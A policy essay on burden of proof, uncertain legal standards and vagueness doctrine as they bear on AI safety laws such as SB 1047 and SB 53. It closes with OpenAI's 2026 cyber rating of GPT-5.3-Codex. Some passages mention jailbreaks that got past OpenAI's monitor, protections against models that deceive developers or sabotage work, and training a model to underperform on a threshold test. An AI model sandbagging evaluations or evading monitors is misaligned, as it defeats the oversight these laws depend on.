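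The judges struck down a vague rule but left an even vaguer statute in place. A phrase like "adequate protection" is workable because an expert agency turns it into detailed requirements and checks that each plant meets them before the plant operates. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 required an agency to approve models, so developers would have had to interpret the general wording themselves.

Operators also need permission for significant changes. The Environmental Law Reporter (1987) summarizes a case about new racks for storing fuel rods at the Diablo Canyon plant, which established that the NRC had to hold a hearing before a change that made a new kind of accident possible. A law on post-training modifications would need a similar rule, except that only the operator can change a licensed reactor.

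### Aircraft and one in a billion

An aircraft manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its design meets a standard that is stricter for more severe failures. The rule for large airplanes, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single fault. A hazardous failure, which is less severe, must be "extremely remote", and a major failure, which is less severe still, must be "remote".

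The FAA has long interpreted "extremely improbable" as a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight. The circular *AC 25.1309-1* explains the figure. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The FAA assumed, as a convenient guess, that an airliner might have about 100 potentially catastrophic failures. To keep their combined rate at the historical level, each had to occur no more than once in a billion hours.

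Nobody can test an airliner for a billion hours, so manufacturers rely mainly on analysis. They measure how often components fail and calculate how often the failures would combine. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation is wrong if contaminated fuel can stop both pumps at once, so engineers also look for shared causes of failure. The FAA's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers how to justify the assumptions and data as well as how to calculate the probability.

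Engineers must also consider faults that go unnoticed, such as a backup pump that failed weeks ago. The current rule requires them to eliminate significant faults of this kind as far as practical. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) made the criteria for safety assessments more uniform across an aircraft's systems.

Software doesn't fit this method because it doesn't wear out at a measurable rate, and Butler and Finelli calculated that testing cannot establish such low failure rates either. The FAA therefore accepts evidence about how engineers developed the software. Under an industry standard called DO-178, they have to trace the code to written requirements and test it more thoroughly the more serious a failure would be. AI developers could also offer evidence of a careful process when a probability is too small to measure, but they couldn't follow the process in DO-178, since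 nobody writes a model's weights line by line to meet a requirement.

The analysis can also go wrong before anyone calculates a probability. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a faulty reading from a single sensor could make the flight-control software push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not classified this as catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Testers can make the same kind of mistake in an inability argument when they assume they know how people will use a model.

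### Benzene, new chemicals and British employers

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates dangerous substances in American workplaces, cut the limit for benzene from 10 parts per million in air to 1. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukemia at high doses. OSHA had little evidence about the risk at 10 parts per million and relied on a general policy for carcinogens, which presumed that no dose was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise. Industry therefore had to prove a negative. As the U.S. Supreme Court summed up OSHA's position, there was no evidence that there was "*not* some risk, however small".

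The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, though the majority disagreed on the reasons. In the leading opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people don't consider driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA first had to find that workers faced a significant risk. Stevens worried that, under the agency's policy, OSHA could impose enormous costs for each of the thousands of known or suspected carcinogens in workplaces without showing any real benefit.

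Stevens also wrote that OSHA had to show the risk was more likely than not to be significant. Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion, though later courts have followed it. Stevens thought OSHA could still regulate effectively with this burden. It could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and it didn't have to wait for workers to die. It could also require medical tests for workers exposed to levels below the limit, and lower the limit if the results showed it was too high.

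As an illustration, Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. An industry witness had estimated that benzene at existing levels would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year career, that is about one worker in 2,000. OSHA might therefore have made a respectable case from its opponents' own worst estimate, and it lost largely because it hadn't tried to. In 1987 the agency adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with estimates of the risk, so the burden of proof delayed the limit by nine years but did not change it.

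Congress chose differently for new chemicals. Under a 1976 law, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA unless the agency intervened, so missing evidence favored the company. Since a 2016 reform, the EPA has had to make a finding before production can start. The company can go ahead without restrictions if the EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". If there is too little information to judge, the agency must restrict the chemical until there is more. Missing evidence now counts against the company, although the EPA can clear a chemical while being well short of certain that it is safe.

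The reform left the burden on the EPA for chemicals already in use. The same distinction would make sense for AI. Before release, a developer has the model and the test results, and the public loses only some time by waiting. After release, many businesses may depend on the model, as users of Claude Fable 5 discovered in June, so there is more reason to make the state justify an interruption. But a state with this burden could be very slow to act. The EPA tried to ban most uses of asbestos in 1989, a court overturned most of the ban in 1991, and the agency did not ban the remaining uses of the main type until 2024.

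Britain puts the burden of proof on employers, but over whether they could reasonably have done more. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires them to ensure people's safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". If prosecutors show that an employer exposed someone to a real risk, the employer has to prove that, more likely than not, further precautions weren't reasonably practicable. Since a 1949 case about a coal mine, English courts have expected employers to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

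A British employer must prove that it took every reasonably practicable precaution, not that its workplace is free of danger. It can produce records of what it considered, what it spent and why it rejected other precautions. SB 1047's final draft also set a standard for the developer's conduct, but the state would ordinarily have had to prove that the developer was careless. A law on the British model would be stricter without requiring the impossible. If a developer's tests had missed a hazardous capability, the developer would have to prove that better testing wasn't reasonably practicable.

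### Experiments on dangerous pathogens

Research on pathogens is a closer parallel, because regulators have to judge what an experiment might produce before anyone does it. A 2024 federal policy covered certain experiments if scientists could have "reasonably anticipated" a dangerous result. Under its definition, experts had to expect the result with more than a trivial likelihood, but they didn't have to be confident of it. Results that were technically possible but highly unlikely didn't count. This wording is more useful than "reasonably exclude the possibility", because it specifies whose judgment matters and sets aside remote possibilities.

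In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research and to replace the existing policy on it. The order covers research that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. The word "achieves" is awkward for researchers because they may not know what an experiment will achieve until they have done it. A team could produce a more transmissible virus without wanting or expecting to, and only then learn that the order had covered its work from the start.

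On July 20, 2026, the United States Government (2026) issued the replacement, a policy that prohibits federal funding for such research. Earlier rules centered on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy centers on the potential consequences of the research (Cobb, 2026). A list is easy to apply but misses anything that isn't on it. A definition based on consequences misses less, but researchers have to predict what their work could lead to before they know whether the definition applies to them. SB 1047 also defined hazardous capabilities by their consequences.

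According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research largely keeps the wording of the 2025 order. Researchers must identify work that might produce a seriously harmful agent and assess its risks and benefits before they apply for funding. An independent board will review the proposals. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the government planned for the policy to take effect in mid-November.

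The policy's critics included Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of such research. He thought it could turn out too loose or too strict, depending on how officials applied it. About 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 remain on hold. Roughly half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If the policy was meant to prevent pandemics, its definition seems to have covered much work that was unlikely to start one.

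The policy is less strict about AI than about laboratory work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will continue to fund biological research that uses AI, and that a group of officials will monitor this research.

### A gun-safety rule that nobody could meet

If SB 1047 had become law, a developer might have asked a court to strike it down, arguing that nobody can prove a capability is absent. California's courts had already considered a similar argument about guns. In 2007 the legislature required new models of semiautomatic pistol to stamp microscopic identifying marks on each cartridge case in two places. The requirement took effect in 2013, after the state's Department of Justice certified that no patents restricted the technology, but not that it worked.

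A trade association sued, citing a maxim in California's Civil Code that "the law never requires impossibilities". In *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. State of California* (2018), the California Supreme Court assumed for the purposes of the case that compliance was impossible, but still upheld the requirement. The judges held that the maxim helps courts interpret statutes but doesn't allow them to strike one down. Impossibility can excuse a person from complying if the legislature would have wanted an exception. In 1931, for example, the court excused an irrigation district from drainage work that would have ruined it financially. But the judges held that the pistol law didn't allow such exceptions. Justice Ming Chin agreed with the result but would have let courts make exceptions in particular cases.

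The state's lawyers had argued that legislatures often pass laws to force an industry to innovate, according to the Washington Examiner's *California Supreme Court throws out lawsuit challenging unusual bullet identification law*. The association's lawyer replied that it had only wanted to block enforcement until the technology existed. The state's argument has some merit for AI, because a strict law could push developers to invent better methods of elicitation. But no invention will let them try every prompt, so a law that demanded certainty would not force any innovation.

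A court would probably have read SB 1047 more leniently than a requirement for two stamped marks, because words like "reasonable" leave room for interpretation. The maxim could have helped a developer argue that "reasonably exclude" didn't mean "exclude with certainty", but it wouldn't have helped the developer get the law struck down.

Under the pistol law, shops could keep selling models already on the state's approved list, but manufacturers could add hardly any new ones. In 2023 the legislature repealed the requirement. The California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping* explains that the department must now investigate whether the technology is viable before later requirements apply. A separate lawsuit has also helped manufacturers. CRPA's *New Handguns Added to California Roster Pursuant to Boland v. Bonta* (2026), a notice from a gun-rights group, reports that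 the state added 25 models in September 2026. An AI law that no new model could satisfy might have a similar effect, keeping older models on sale while excluding newer ones that might be safer.

### What carries over to AI

The table compares the main features of these laws.

| Law | Who has the burden | Standard | How it defines the hazard | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food additives | Company | Reasonable certainty | Harm from the intended use | The FDA approves additives without proof of absolute harmlessness |
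| Delaney Clause | Nobody has to prove absence; a positive finding triggers the ban | No risk allowed after that finding | Causing cancer in people or animals | Congress exempted pesticide residues in 1996 |
| Nuclear plants | License applicant | Adequate protection | Danger to public health and safety | Courts accept some risk |
| Large aircraft | Manufacturer | About one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures | Failures graded by severity | Manufacturers rely on analysis as well as tests |
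| US workplaces | Agency | More likely than not | Significant risk of serious illness | OSHA lost in 1980 and adopted the same benzene limit in 1987 |
| New US chemicals since 2016 | Company loses if evidence is missing | Not likely to present an unreasonable risk | Harm from intended, known or reasonably foreseen uses | The EPA must make a finding before manufacture |
| British workplaces | Employer, once prosecutors show a risk | Did all that was reasonably practicable | Exposing people to a real risk | Employers defend their conduct |
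| US-funded pathogen research | Researcher identifies the risk and a board reviews it | Expert judgment | Seven dangerous outcomes | About 40 projects are on hold |
| California pistols, 2013–2023 | Manufacturer | Exact compliance | Lack of a required feature | Few new models until the law changed |

Several of these laws put the burden of proof on the company, and companies can meet it because the laws require much less than certainty. That is good evidence against the claim that no developer could ever meet a duty to show that a capability is absent. The laws also suggest who should bear the burden and when. Companies usually bear it before a new product goes on sale, when they hold most of the information. But these laws depend on conditions that AI often doesn't meet.

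A food additive is the same molecule whoever makes it, and an airliner is built to an approved design. A company that wants to make a major change to another company's aircraft design needs its own FAA approval and must show that the modified aircraft is safe. Early drafts of SB 1047 instead held the original developer responsible for many of the changes other people made to its model. The aviation rule seems fairer and could work for businesses that build products on a private model. It would be almost useless for open weights, because an attacker who fine-tunes a downloaded copy won't apply for approval.

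Aircraft engineers can list what might fail because they chose the parts and know what each is for. AI developers don't choose a model's abilities one by one, and often discover them after training. They can list the harms they worry about and work backward to the abilities each would require, as in an inability argument, but they have no failure rates to calculate with.

The older laws also draw on experience of harm. The FAA derived its one-in-a-billion figure from decades of accidents. OSHA could study workers who had breathed high concentrations of benzene, and then had to estimate the effect of smaller doses, which lay between the known harm and none. Regulators of AI have no record of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks. They can study smaller incidents, such as ordinary cybercrime, but would have to extrapolate from these to much larger harms with no known upper limit.

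Deliberate misuse is the largest difference between these laws and AI safety law. The FDA assesses whether an additive is safe in its intended use, not whether someone could use it as a poison. The one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft covers accidental failures, not hijacking. An attacker using an AI model searches for failures on purpose and keeps trying prompts until one works.

The NRC accounts for attackers by specifying the kind of assault that a nuclear plant's guards must be able to defeat, including the attackers' likely weapons and whether they have help from an insider. It keeps some of the details secret and tests the guards with mock attacks. Its rules don't require plants to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States, which is the government's responsibility. An AI law could similarly require a developer to show that its model wouldn't enable a novice or a small criminal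 group to cause mass harm, and leave hostile states to the government. That would settle whose abilities to assume when judging how much a model helps, which SB 1047 left open. But a developer can't recall its model's weights once it has published them, whereas a plant that does badly in a mock attack can retrain its guards before a real one.

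## What uncertainty about a legal line does to compliance

Several older safety laws became workable once officials turned a word such as "safe" or "improbable" into a number. SB 1047's drafters never did this for "significantly more difficult", so a developer would have had to guess how a court would read the phrase. This kind of uncertainty can make companies too careful, as they often complain, but it can also lead a company to give up on being careful at all.

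### Too much care or too little

Craswell and Calfee (1984), in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, described both effects, and Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out the mathematics. In their model, a firm chooses how careful to be before it learns what level of care a court will require. More care costs more, but it lowers the chance of a penalty. The firm may also escape the penalty if the court is lenient, which makes care less attractive.

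Suppose each unit of care costs 1, and a firm pays a penalty of 100 if it takes less care than the court requires. The firm's best guess is that the court will require 50 units, and its uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around that figure. If the firm takes *x* units of care, its expected cost is

*x* + 100 × (chance that the court requires more than *x*).

An additional unit of care is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a penalty by more than one percentage point. The table shows how the firm's choice changes with the standard deviation, which measures the firm's uncertainty.

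| Standard deviation | Best positive level of care | Chance of a penalty at that level | Expected cost at that level | Expected cost of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 60 | 2% | 62 | 100 |
| 25 | 74 | 17% | 91 | 98 |
| 35 | 68 | 30% | 98 | 92 |

A firm that knows the legal line takes exactly 50 units of precaution. If its uncertainty about the line has a standard deviation of 5 units, the firm is about 95 percent sure that the court will require between 40 and 60 units, and its cheapest choice is about 60, which includes a safety margin of ten units.

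With a standard deviation of 35, the firm does best to take no care. The possible requirements are so spread out that each of the first 32 units of care lowers the chance of a penalty by less than one percentage point, which saves less than the unit costs. The next 36 units save slightly more than they cost, but not enough to make up the loss. Taking no care has an expected cost of only about 92, because there is an 8 percent chance that the court will require none.

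As uncertainty grows, the firm's care rises to about 74 units, falls slightly, and then drops to zero once the standard deviation passes about 30.

A legislature might try to fix this by doubling the penalty to 200. The very uncertain firm would then go from taking no care to taking about 95 units, nearly twice what the court is most likely to require. Two developers facing the same vague law could therefore react in opposite ways if one has more to lose. Some people predicted that SB 1047 would scare developers away from harmless releases, while others thought it was too weak to change much, and each group could have been right about some companies.

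An overly cautious AI developer might withhold a harmless model or block thousands of innocent requests, while a developer that takes too little care might run a few cheap tests and hope for a lenient court.

### Penalties that scale with the fault

In the example, a firm pays the same penalty however far it falls short of the line. Calfee and Craswell also considered penalties that grow with the shortfall, which change the result a great deal.

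If the firm pays 2 for each unit by which it falls short, it takes 50 units of care however uncertain it is. At 50 units, the court is as likely as not to require more, so one more unit would save the firm 2 half the time, or 1 on average, which is what the unit costs. If the firm paid only 1 per missing unit, it would take no care, because a unit of care would cost just as much and the court might not require it. Calfee and Craswell derived a general rule for such penalties, which is to multiply the harm from the shortfall by one over the chance of being held liable. Here that chance is one half, so the multiplier is 2.

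Courts don't usually calculate damages this way after an accident. A negligent company often has to pay for the whole accident, even if it was only slightly careless. Calfee and Craswell found that under that rule, uncertainty can lead a firm to take either too much or too little care. SB 1047 set only a maximum for civil penalties, so a court could have imposed a smaller penalty for a smaller fault. But if a developer's carelessness had contributed to a catastrophe, the victims' losses would have been just as large whether the developer had fallen slightly short of the required care or grossly neglected it.

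Uncertainty can raise a firm's expected cost even when it doesn't change the firm's behavior. With the penalty of 2 per missing unit, the expected cost is 54 when the standard deviation is 5 and 78 when it is 35. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), Baker and Raskolnikov showed that greater uncertainty generally hurts firms if penalties rise with the size of the violation, or if regulators are more likely to pursue serious violations. This is because a firm gains nothing by clearing the line easily but pays more for missing it badly.

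Baker and Raskolnikov use this to explain why large companies lobby for clear rules and will accept stricter ones to get them. In the example with the fixed penalty, the very uncertain firm would prefer a definite requirement of 90 units, because its best option under uncertainty costs 92. OpenAI's request that California accept compliance with the EU's Code of Practice fits this pattern.

The basic model leaves out losses beyond the legal penalty. A developer that loses a lawsuit over a dangerous AI model may also lose customers, staff and political support. These losses work like a larger penalty, so a company that might otherwise do nothing could become very cautious. The firm in the basic model is also indifferent to risk. Calfee and Craswell showed that a firm that dislikes risk leans further toward too much care, at least when it would have to pay for all the harm.

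Companies also deal with the same officials year after year. They can ask how an official reads the law, and a company that does nothing one year can expect more scrutiny the next. Each decided case also makes the legal line a little clearer, but a law about mass-casualty attacks may produce no cases until after a disaster.

Scholars have developed this theory much further than they have tested it. In *Probabilistic Compliance*, Raskolnikov calls uncertain legal standards "pervasive but understudied" and argues on theoretical grounds that lower uncertainty tends to make firms take more compliant positions. In survey experiments with several hundred students in Israel and the United States, participants reacted differently to uncertainty about what the law requires and uncertainty about whether anyone will enforce it. In the model, the two are equivalent because both lower the chance of a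 penalty. The work shows that a vague rule does not automatically produce strict compliance, but the figures above are not a reliable way to predict an AI developer's behavior, because students answering questions about an imaginary case are a poor guide to a company with a legal department.

### Rules and standards

Lawmakers can reduce uncertainty by settling a law's details in advance. Legal scholars call such a law a rule, and they call a law a standard if a court works out its details after people have acted. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard.

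*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two by cost. Lawmakers have to investigate a subject before writing a rule, so rules cost more to write. Standards cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to investigate each case. Rules are therefore usually better for common, similar situations, where one investigation benefits thousands of people. If a situation is rare or each case is different, lawmakers may spend a lot on a rule that hardly anyone uses.

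AI has features that favor each side of this comparison. Only a handful of companies train the most powerful models, which favors a standard. But each company would have to do the same expensive research to find out what the standard requires. Suppose it costs $10 million to develop a good test of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. If six developers each do this, they spend $60 million and may get six different answers, whereas the state could pay once and publish the result. But if the test works for only six months and the state takes two years to replace it, developers will spend most of that time complying with a test that no longer measures the danger.

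A test named in a law could easily become outdated. The UK's AI Security Institute expected its hardest simulated network to last much longer as a test than it did, and Anthropic has dropped or planned to retire tests that were no longer informative. A law that named one of those tests in 2025 might now burden every new model or none.

Companies can also avoid legal duties by staying just below a precise line. If duties begin at 10²⁶ operations, a developer can stop just short of that number and improve the model by other means. If duties begin at a score of 80 percent on a virology test, a developer can train the model to do badly on that test, perhaps without making it any less useful to an attacker. A vague definition is harder to evade because a court can consider what the company was trying to do, but it also gives an honest company little notice of what the law requires.

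Kaplow treats when lawmakers settle a law's details and how many details it has as separate questions. SB 1047's computing threshold was a very simple rule. It covered large models that were harmless and missed smaller ones that might be dangerous, which was Newsom's main complaint. A more detailed rule could also consider, for example, whether the developer had trained the model on biological data, and a standard could list many factors for a court to consider. More detail can make a law more accurate, but it also gives developers more to study and lawmakers more to keep up to date.

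Some uncertainty may be worth keeping. Lang (2016) presents a model in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen* in which an uncertain legal threshold makes society better off. Muchmore (2016) argues in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* that a steady, moderate amount of uncertainty is probably better than large swings between clarity and confusion. Muchmore also warns that demands for certainty are rarely neutral, because they are often really arguments about who should gain and who should lose. For example, a company that never plans to exceed 10²⁶ operations would especially welcome a clear line there.

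Lawmakers can combine a vague phrase with a fixed standard by defining the harm in general terms and letting an agency publish a safe harbor, which is a list of tests and precautions that it will accept as sufficient until a certain date. If an agency in the earlier example promised to accept 60 units of care, even the firm with a standard deviation of 35 would take 60 units instead of none, because that would cost much less than 92. The courts' line would be just as vague as before, but few firms would need to find it. The agency would have to choose the 60 units well, since firms would have little reason to do more, even if the danger grew.

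If an agency approves each model before release, a company may benefit from uncertainty, according to *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*. When a cautious regulator would normally refuse, more uncertainty gives the company a better chance of approval, and a refusal doesn't lead to a penalty.

### How vague a law may be

The US Constitution also limits how vague a law can be. Under the vagueness doctrine, a law must give people fair notice of what it prohibits and give officials enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Courts apply this test more strictly to some laws than to others. The main case on this difference is the Supreme Court's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982), which concerned a law that defined products by their harmful use.

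The Illinois village had an ordinance requiring businesses to get a license before selling anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop called The Flipside sold records and jewelry, but also water pipes, colored rolling papers and a mirror painted with the word "Cocaine". When its owner asked which items the ordinance covered, the village attorney advised him to clear one section of the store. The shop sued before anyone had tried to punish it. A federal appeals court struck down the ordinance because it was unclear about some products, such as ordinary pipes.

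All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that decision. The Court held that a business challenging such a law as a whole, rather than its use in a particular case, must show that it is "impermissibly vague in all of its applications". The Flipside couldn't do this because it sold roach clips, which hold the end of a marijuana cigarette. The police chief had never seen anyone use one for anything else.

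The U.S. Supreme Court said it judges economic regulation more leniently because such laws often cover a narrow subject, and because businesses can be expected to read them before acting and can ask officials what they mean. Courts also tolerate more vagueness if the penalties are civil rather than criminal, and if the law punishes only people who intend the forbidden result. They tolerate less if the law threatens constitutional rights such as free speech. The village admitted that its ordinance was "quasi-criminal", so the justices applied a relatively strict test, which the ordinance still passed.

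The village's officials had disagreed about which items were covered. The justices acknowledged a risk of unfair enforcement, but thought that the village could reduce it by issuing more detailed regulations and that the shop could return to court if officials abused the law.

Laws without these features fare worse in court. In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance against loitering, pointing out that it was a criminal law with no intent requirement, unlike one that "simply regulates business behavior". In *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, Rice criticizes these categories as blunt. They seem too blunt for AI law, since a civil penalty of tens of millions of dollars could matter more to a company than a small criminal fine.

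The Court has since become less willing to uphold a law just because it has one clear application. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it struck down a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people with past convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". It did so even though some crimes clearly fit that description, because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime, estimate its risk, and decide without further guidance how much risk was enough. The Court added that laws applying a word such as "substantial" to what somebody actually did are generally acceptable.

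### An order that nobody could enforce

A vague duty can survive a constitutional challenge and still be hard for a regulator to enforce. The Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) concerned a medical laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Around 2005, someone, probably the billing manager, installed the music-sharing program LimeWire on the manager's work computer, against company policy. The program exposed a file with the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of 9,300 people. A security firm found the file, tried to sell LabMD its services, and eventually arranged for the file to reach the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

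The FTC can act against "unfair" business practices, and it decided that LabMD's security had been unreasonable. In 2016 it ordered the company to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect people's data. The order was to last at least 20 years, although LabMD had already stopped operating.

The Eleventh Circuit assumed, without deciding, that LabMD had broken the law by failing to take reasonable precautions, but it still threw out the FTC's order. A company that violates such an order can face a penalty of up to $41,484 for each violation or each day, so the order has to specify what the company must do. The court said the FTC's order "says precious little about how this is to be accomplished", according to Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018).

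If the FTC returned to court to have LabMD held in contempt for disobeying an injunction, it would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. The FTC's expert might testify that a reasonable company would have used a particular precaution, and LabMD's expert might disagree. If the order never mentioned that precaution, the judge would have no good way to find a clear violation. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2018), the court's view was that the FTC could never prove a practice unreasonable to that standard. If the judge sided with the FTC each time and added the missing precaution to the order, the court would end up managing the company's security program.

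By contrast, the judges thought an FTC order to "eliminate the possibility that employees could install unauthorized programs" would have been easy to enforce. Such an order is much more absolute than one requiring "reasonable" security, and it appears to demand proof of a negative. But LabMD could have met it by changing the settings on a limited number of its own computers, and an inspector could have checked them. A strict demand can be easier to enforce than a mild one if it concerns something the company controls and others can inspect.

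The decision left in place the FTC's general power to act against careless companies, and the agency has since made its data-security orders more specific.

### How a duty about hazardous capabilities would fare

A court would probably have rejected a vagueness challenge to SB 1047 as a whole. The bill regulated businesses, its main penalties were civil, and the companies it covered could afford excellent lawyers. It also clearly applied to some models, such as one that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent.

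Many of the critics' complaints concerned how much the bill covered, which is a different problem from vagueness. In *Hoffman Estates*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that if the ordinance had covered every kind of pipe, a seller of corncob pipes could have called it too broad but not unclear. Similarly, a law that imposed duties on every model able to write computer code might be foolish, but developers would know whether it applied to them.

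Some features would have helped a challenger. A shop can usually tell what a roach clip was designed for, but a hazardous capability depends on what somebody could do with a general-purpose model, and the drafters never settled how much help was too much. The duties of care also applied whether or not a developer intended harm. The clause on other harms "of comparable severity" would have been the easiest to challenge, since developers had to imagine an unnamed harm and then decide whether it was severe enough. A court could have struck down that clause and kept the rest.

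A challenger might also have argued that publishing a model's weights is speech. Some federal courts have treated computer source code as speech, and courts would have had to decide whether weights are similar. If they are, the stricter test for laws that affect speech would have applied.

Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law on disclosing training data, arguing among other things that it was unconstitutionally vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law and faulted the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The company appealed, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports. The law concerns facts a developer already has, so a duty based on what a model might enable would be harder to defend against a vagueness challenge.

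A developer would have a much better case if the state tried to punish it over a borderline model, such as the coding model that speeds up an expert's search for a software flaw. A judge might well decide that the company had no fair notice, or avoid the constitutional question by reading the definition narrowly. Either way, unless the state first published clearer guidance, it could confidently enforce the law only in extreme cases.

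*LabMD* would matter most when the state asked for an injunction. The decision doesn't bind California courts, but its reasoning would apply to an order telling a developer to "take reasonable care" or to stop offering models with hazardous capabilities. The developer could face severe sanctions for misjudging the same vague words that had caused the dispute. That objection would be much weaker against an order to withdraw a specific model until outside testers had repeated a specific test on a version trained not to refuse. Before asking for such an order, the attorney general would have to decide what counts as adequate testing, which the drafters had left to developers and courts.

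SB 53 avoids some of this difficulty because each large developer has to write down its own thresholds and follow them. A court can order a company to keep a promise to run a particular test before every release, but if the company promises only "appropriate" testing, the court will have the same trouble the FTC had with LabMD.

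## How unclear thresholds were handled in 2026

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. Under that law, each large developer writes its own safety framework, so the dispute was about what OpenAI had meant by the wording of its framework. Later in the year, state prosecutors and federal officials also had to decide how to handle unclear thresholds, and they avoided defining them in public.

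### A High rating without proof

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software and can work on long tasks as an agent. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had earlier called this threshold "pretty vague" and warned that AI might greatly help human hackers before automating anything.

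To apply the definition, OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm in either of these ways. Each had required the ability to find advanced exploits, carry out an attack from start to finish, and work consistently. The company chose a benchmark and a pass mark for each ability. It considers passing all three benchmarks necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because its simulated networks have no defenders who might notice an attack.

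Earlier models had failed at least one of the three tests, and OpenAI had rated them below High. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, though it improved a lot on only one. It did no better than its predecessor on professional capture-the-flag challenges, and scored 90 percent at exploiting flaws in web applications, compared with its predecessor's 87 percent. On the simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, while its predecessor completed 8. Irregular also tested the model on a separate set of multi-stage attacks, and it solved none of them.

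OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High, but would treat it as High because it "cannot rule out the possibility". This is precautionary classification, which means treating a model as over a threshold because the developer can't show that it is under. A company that does this no longer claims that the capability is absent, so it doesn't have to prove that and relies on safeguards instead.

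According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI was already planning in December as though each new model could reach High, after its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises had risen from 27 to 76 percent in three months. When the model came out, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed no doubt, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

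Because of the rating, OpenAI monitored conversations about hacking, sent some risky requests to a weaker model, and asked people who often used the most dangerous functions to verify their identity. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only about a quarter of the responses that the monitor flagged belonged to the categories it was meant to detect.

The monitor also failed to stop experts. Testers who spent 1,375 hours attacking it found six complete universal jailbreaks, and AISI developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that these findings should not block the release, since it could still ban users who got past the monitor and fix known weaknesses. A cautious rating therefore meant that OpenAI had stopped arguing that the model was too weak to need protection, but it did not guarantee that the protection was strong.

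### The safeguards OpenAI left out

Once OpenAI had accepted the rating, the dispute moved to what the rating required. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI makes a general promise not to release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the model's risks. A High rating in cybersecurity is also supposed to trigger protections against misalignment when the company uses the model heavily for its own research. These protections are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their work.

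The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, claimed that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these protections. The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In the system card released with the model, it had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and explained that it meant to require the protections only when High hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had also promised to clarify this in future versions of the framework.

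This reading was important because OpenAI did not claim to have adequate protections. It checked its internal use of the model only after it had happened, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate if the stricter requirement applied.

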